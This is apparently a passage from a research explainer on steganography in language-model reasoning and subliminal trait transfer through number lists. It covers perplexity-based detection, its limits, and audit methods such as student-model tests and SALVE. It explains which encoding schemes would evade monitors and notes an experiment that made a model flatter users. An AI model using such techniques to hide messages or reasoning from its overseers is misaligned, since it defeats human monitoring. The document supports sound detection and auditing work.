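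Cachin proved that schemes with zero relative entropy are also possible in theory, if the distribution of ordinary messages meets certain conditions. Against such a scheme, a detector flags the same share of ordinary text as of text with hidden messages, however many messages it examines, so no test of the text alone beats chance. The auditor would need other evidence, such as the receiver's decisions.

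### The missing sample of ordinary text

Cachin's calculation requires the distribution of ordinary text. Anwar and colleagues argue that defining this distribution for a language model's reasoning is circular. To collect a sample of harmless reasoning, the auditor would first have to know which texts contain no code, which is what the test is supposed to determine. If the model was already using a code when the auditor collected the sample, the sample contains the code too, and later coded texts will look normal by comparison.

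Another model's reasoning is not a safe substitute, because normal reasoning varies considerably between models and training methods. A test comparing two models could easily detect a difference in style, much as the blind classifiers for membership tests detected differences in date.

Researchers often ask another language model whether a text looks suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues point out that this check can miss coded text that looks normal and flag strange text that results from harmless training. They show a passage of reasoning by OpenAI's model o3 with very unusual word choices, and nobody can tell from the passage whether it is an attempt at a code.

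### Looking for surprising words

A hidden message may force a writer to choose words that don't quite fit. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives each token xᵢ the probability p(xᵢ), based on the tokens before it, then for a text of T tokens

H = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ)

is the average surprise in bits, and the perplexity is 2^H. A text in which every token had probability 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8.

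In March 2026, Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, gave a theoretical reason to expect higher perplexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, and a million coin flips almost always have a complexity close to a million bits. Suppose someone rewrites a text M₁ as M₂, keeping its meaning and adding a hidden message m. The theorem states that

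K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(m) − O(log n)

where n is the combined length of the two texts and the last term grows only slowly with n. The proof assumes that one can recover both the original text and the message from M₂, so a program that prints M₂ can't be much shorter than one that prints both. No program can compute K for every text, but a text that is hard to compress is usually also hard for a language model to predict. Shportko therefore uses perplexity as a substitute.

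The assumption about recovery is strong, because a rewritten sentence rarely determines the exact wording it replaced. If rewriting discards some of the old wording, adding a message can leave the complexity unchanged or even lower it. The theorem also can't guarantee detection in general, because no score calculated from the text, including perplexity, can detect a scheme with zero relative entropy.

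Shportko tested the idea on 300 short texts made from excerpts of the novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each sentence to suggest one of eight colours, so each sentence encoded 3 bits. To suggest red, it added the word "bloodshed" to a sentence about finishing a project. A decoder identified the right colour for 95.7% of the sentences, compared with 12.5% by chance. Shportko then scored the texts with Binoculars, a tool for recognising AI-written text. Binoculars divides the logarithm of a text's perplexity by a similar quantity calculated from two related models, to adjust for texts that are hard to predict anyway.

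Across 300 pairs, the encoded texts scored 1.65 on average and their paraphrases 1.34. A difference this consistent would arise by chance less than one time in a million (p = 5.7 × 10⁻⁷). But the encoded text scored higher in only 63.3% of the pairs, so an auditor who saw both versions and picked the one with the higher score would be wrong more than a third of the time. Judging a single text without its paraphrase would be harder still, because the scores of the two groups overlap heavily.

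The experiment also didn't compare encoded texts with the original excerpts. A language model's paraphrase may be more predictable than the text it replaces even if that text contained no message, so part of the difference may come from the paraphrasing. An auditor could check this by paraphrasing the original excerpts and measuring how much their scores fall. The paraphrases also still carried some of the message, since the decoder named the right colour for 54.8% of their sentences.

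Shportko cites an earlier result in which messages in the initial letters of words or lines also raised the score. Rules about colours or initials often force an odd word into a sentence, but a scheme that chose only between equally natural wordings would raise perplexity much less, or not at all. Detecting one scheme is therefore weak evidence that the detector would catch another.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

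In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. The standard experiment has five steps:

1. Give a model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love cats.
2. Ask it to continue thousands of short lists of numbers. After 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, for example, it might write 654, 823, 571.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
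4. Train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student many questions about its favourite animal.

In an experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student trained in this way on 25,800 lists named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Other experiments passed on traits, some of them harmful, through computer code and written reasoning.

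People see nothing about cats in the lists. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud's team also tried having other language models judge the data and putting the data into a model's prompt as examples, but neither method identified the trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini examples from such datasets and had it propose instructions that might have produced them. The model received a score for each proposal and could try again over many rounds, but it never named the right animal in 20 runs. One proposal described "a strict numeric puzzle solver".

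The lists are nonetheless far from secure in Cachin's sense. Hu and colleagues found that the model's average loss in predicting the lists was 0.410 with the teacher's actual instruction and 0.516 with the default one. If these are averages per token, as is usual, the difference is about 0.15 bits per token, or 15 bits over 100 tokens. This difference estimates the relative entropy between the biased and unbiased lists, with the two distributions in the reverse order from Cachin's definition. A few lists should therefore be enough to tell the two sources apart, but only if the auditor has the model and already suspects the right instruction.

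In some models, even the frequencies of the numbers carry much of the trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. Training on these lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. In the OLMo models and these larger models, the trait seems to depend more on which numbers follow which.

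### Why imitation passes on the trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same parameters. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a related result, and a simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how each output on the training prompts changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent with step size η, its parameters move by

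step = η JᵀJΔ

The product of this step with the teacher's change is

Δ · step = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small gradient step, Δ points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, and the student's step strengthens it too. The only exception is when the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs that the student imitates. The calculation doesn't depend on what the prompts are about.

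A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its preference for owls is a + b, and one of its number outputs is 2a − b. The teacher's training raises both parameters by 1, so its number output also rises by 1. The student is trained only to raise 2a − b. A training step of size 0.1 raises a by 0.2 and lowers b by 0.1, so the student's preference for owls rises by 0.1. In a model with different starting parameters, the number output might be b − 2a. A student starting from that model and trained on the same rise of 1 would lower a and raise b, and its preference for owls would fall.

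The theorem covers a single small step, whereas real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examined longer training with a small network that had ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same initial parameters as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. After this training, the student recognised 55% of handwritten digits on average over 100 runs, against about 10% by chance.

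About 78% of the student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component in that direction from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the three outputs just as well as before. A student can therefore imitate the teacher closely without acquiring the trait. The theorem's approximation can also fail if the teacher has changed too much. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which the student's accuracy first rose as the teacher moved away from the shared starting point, then fell.

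An instruction to love cats doesn't change the teacher's parameters, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the standard experiment. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal states in a particular direction, and training on the lists shifts the student's states in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote the lists, students acquired almost none of the trait. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the corresponding shift directly to a model didn't change its stated preference, and students didn't acquire these preferences from lists either.

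### Students with a different starting point

Cloud's team found no transfer between models with different starting parameters, which suggested that transfer requires shared ones. Tang and colleagues tested this with small Pythia models that shared their starting parameters, the order of their original training data, both, or neither. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. The control students were trained on lists from an unbiased model. The last column shows the median rise in the animal's probability among the counted students, in percentage points.

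| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Both (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

All four shares are far above chance, so the effect does not require a shared start, though it was much weaker without one in these models. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that it damaged the student's general language ability. In OLMo models, using the same model as teacher and student worked best, but sharing only the starting parameters gave no clear advantage over sharing nothing.

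Traits pass between model families more easily when the teacher answers ordinary requests in words, even after filters have removed every explicit reference to the trait. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often spot subtle traces of the teacher's preference in such answers, so transfer here may depend less on hidden patterns.

### Training a student as a test

An auditor can turn the experiment into a test by training a student model on the suspect data and comparing it with a control trained on similar data from an unbiased source. The student acts as the decoder, so the auditor doesn't need to know the code or recognise a pattern. If the student reliably acquires a trait that the control lacks, the suspect data must have carried information about that trait. The test needs thousands of outputs, so it can't check a single message.

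A student that shows no change is harder to interpret, because the auditor may have chosen the wrong base model, and even the right one may learn poorly. Tang and colleagues found that some versions of Pythia passed a preference on to other versions more strongly than to copies of themselves.

The training method matters just as much. When Feng and colleagues trained all of the student's parameters, only 3% of its answers named the cat. The student that reached 87% learned from the same lists through a low-rank adapter, a small addition that restricts how the parameters can change. Adding more lists also strengthened the effect, but repeating the same lists did not have the same benefit. The researchers tried several learning rates for each method and reported the one that produced the strongest preference. An auditor who does the same should give the control students as many attempts, since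 the best of many runs can show a strong preference by chance.

A test of the student can also miss the teacher's preference if it uses the wrong questions or the wrong standing instruction. Many Qwen students answer "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mention the teacher's animal in reply to everyday requests, such as one for a short story. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of question. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student with a standing instruction that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals under that instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen. An auditor who tested it only under the Qwen instruction would have missed the preference.

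Hu and colleagues developed a way to look for the trait without training a student or knowing which animal to ask about. They proved that, for most models and with unlimited data, the instruction that best predicts the teacher's answers is the one the teacher received. The proof builds on Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem that different texts produce different internal states. Their method, SALVE, searches for this instruction in three steps:

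1. Put a set of adjustable vectors in place of the instruction, and adjust them until the unchanged model predicts the data as well as possible.
2. Ask the model to repeat its instruction in words.
3. Build up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on data from Qwen2.5-7B. It also identified the animal from lists written by two Llama models, although students trained on those lists in the usual way had hardly changed. The lists therefore contained information about the trait that the usual student test did not detect. When Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the students' system prompt during training and testing, the Llama students acquired the preferences too.

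SALVE named the animal much less often when the researchers had biased the teacher by shifting its internal states directly instead of giving it an instruction. In about a third of those runs, a candidate text named the animal, but SALVE selected another that predicted the data better. The instructions it recovers can also contain invented details. In another experiment, the researchers selected existing pairs of better and worse answers with the aim of making a model flatter its users. One instruction that SALVE recovered from these data contained a promise to give only compliments, but also a warning that the model was "very judgmental about carbs".
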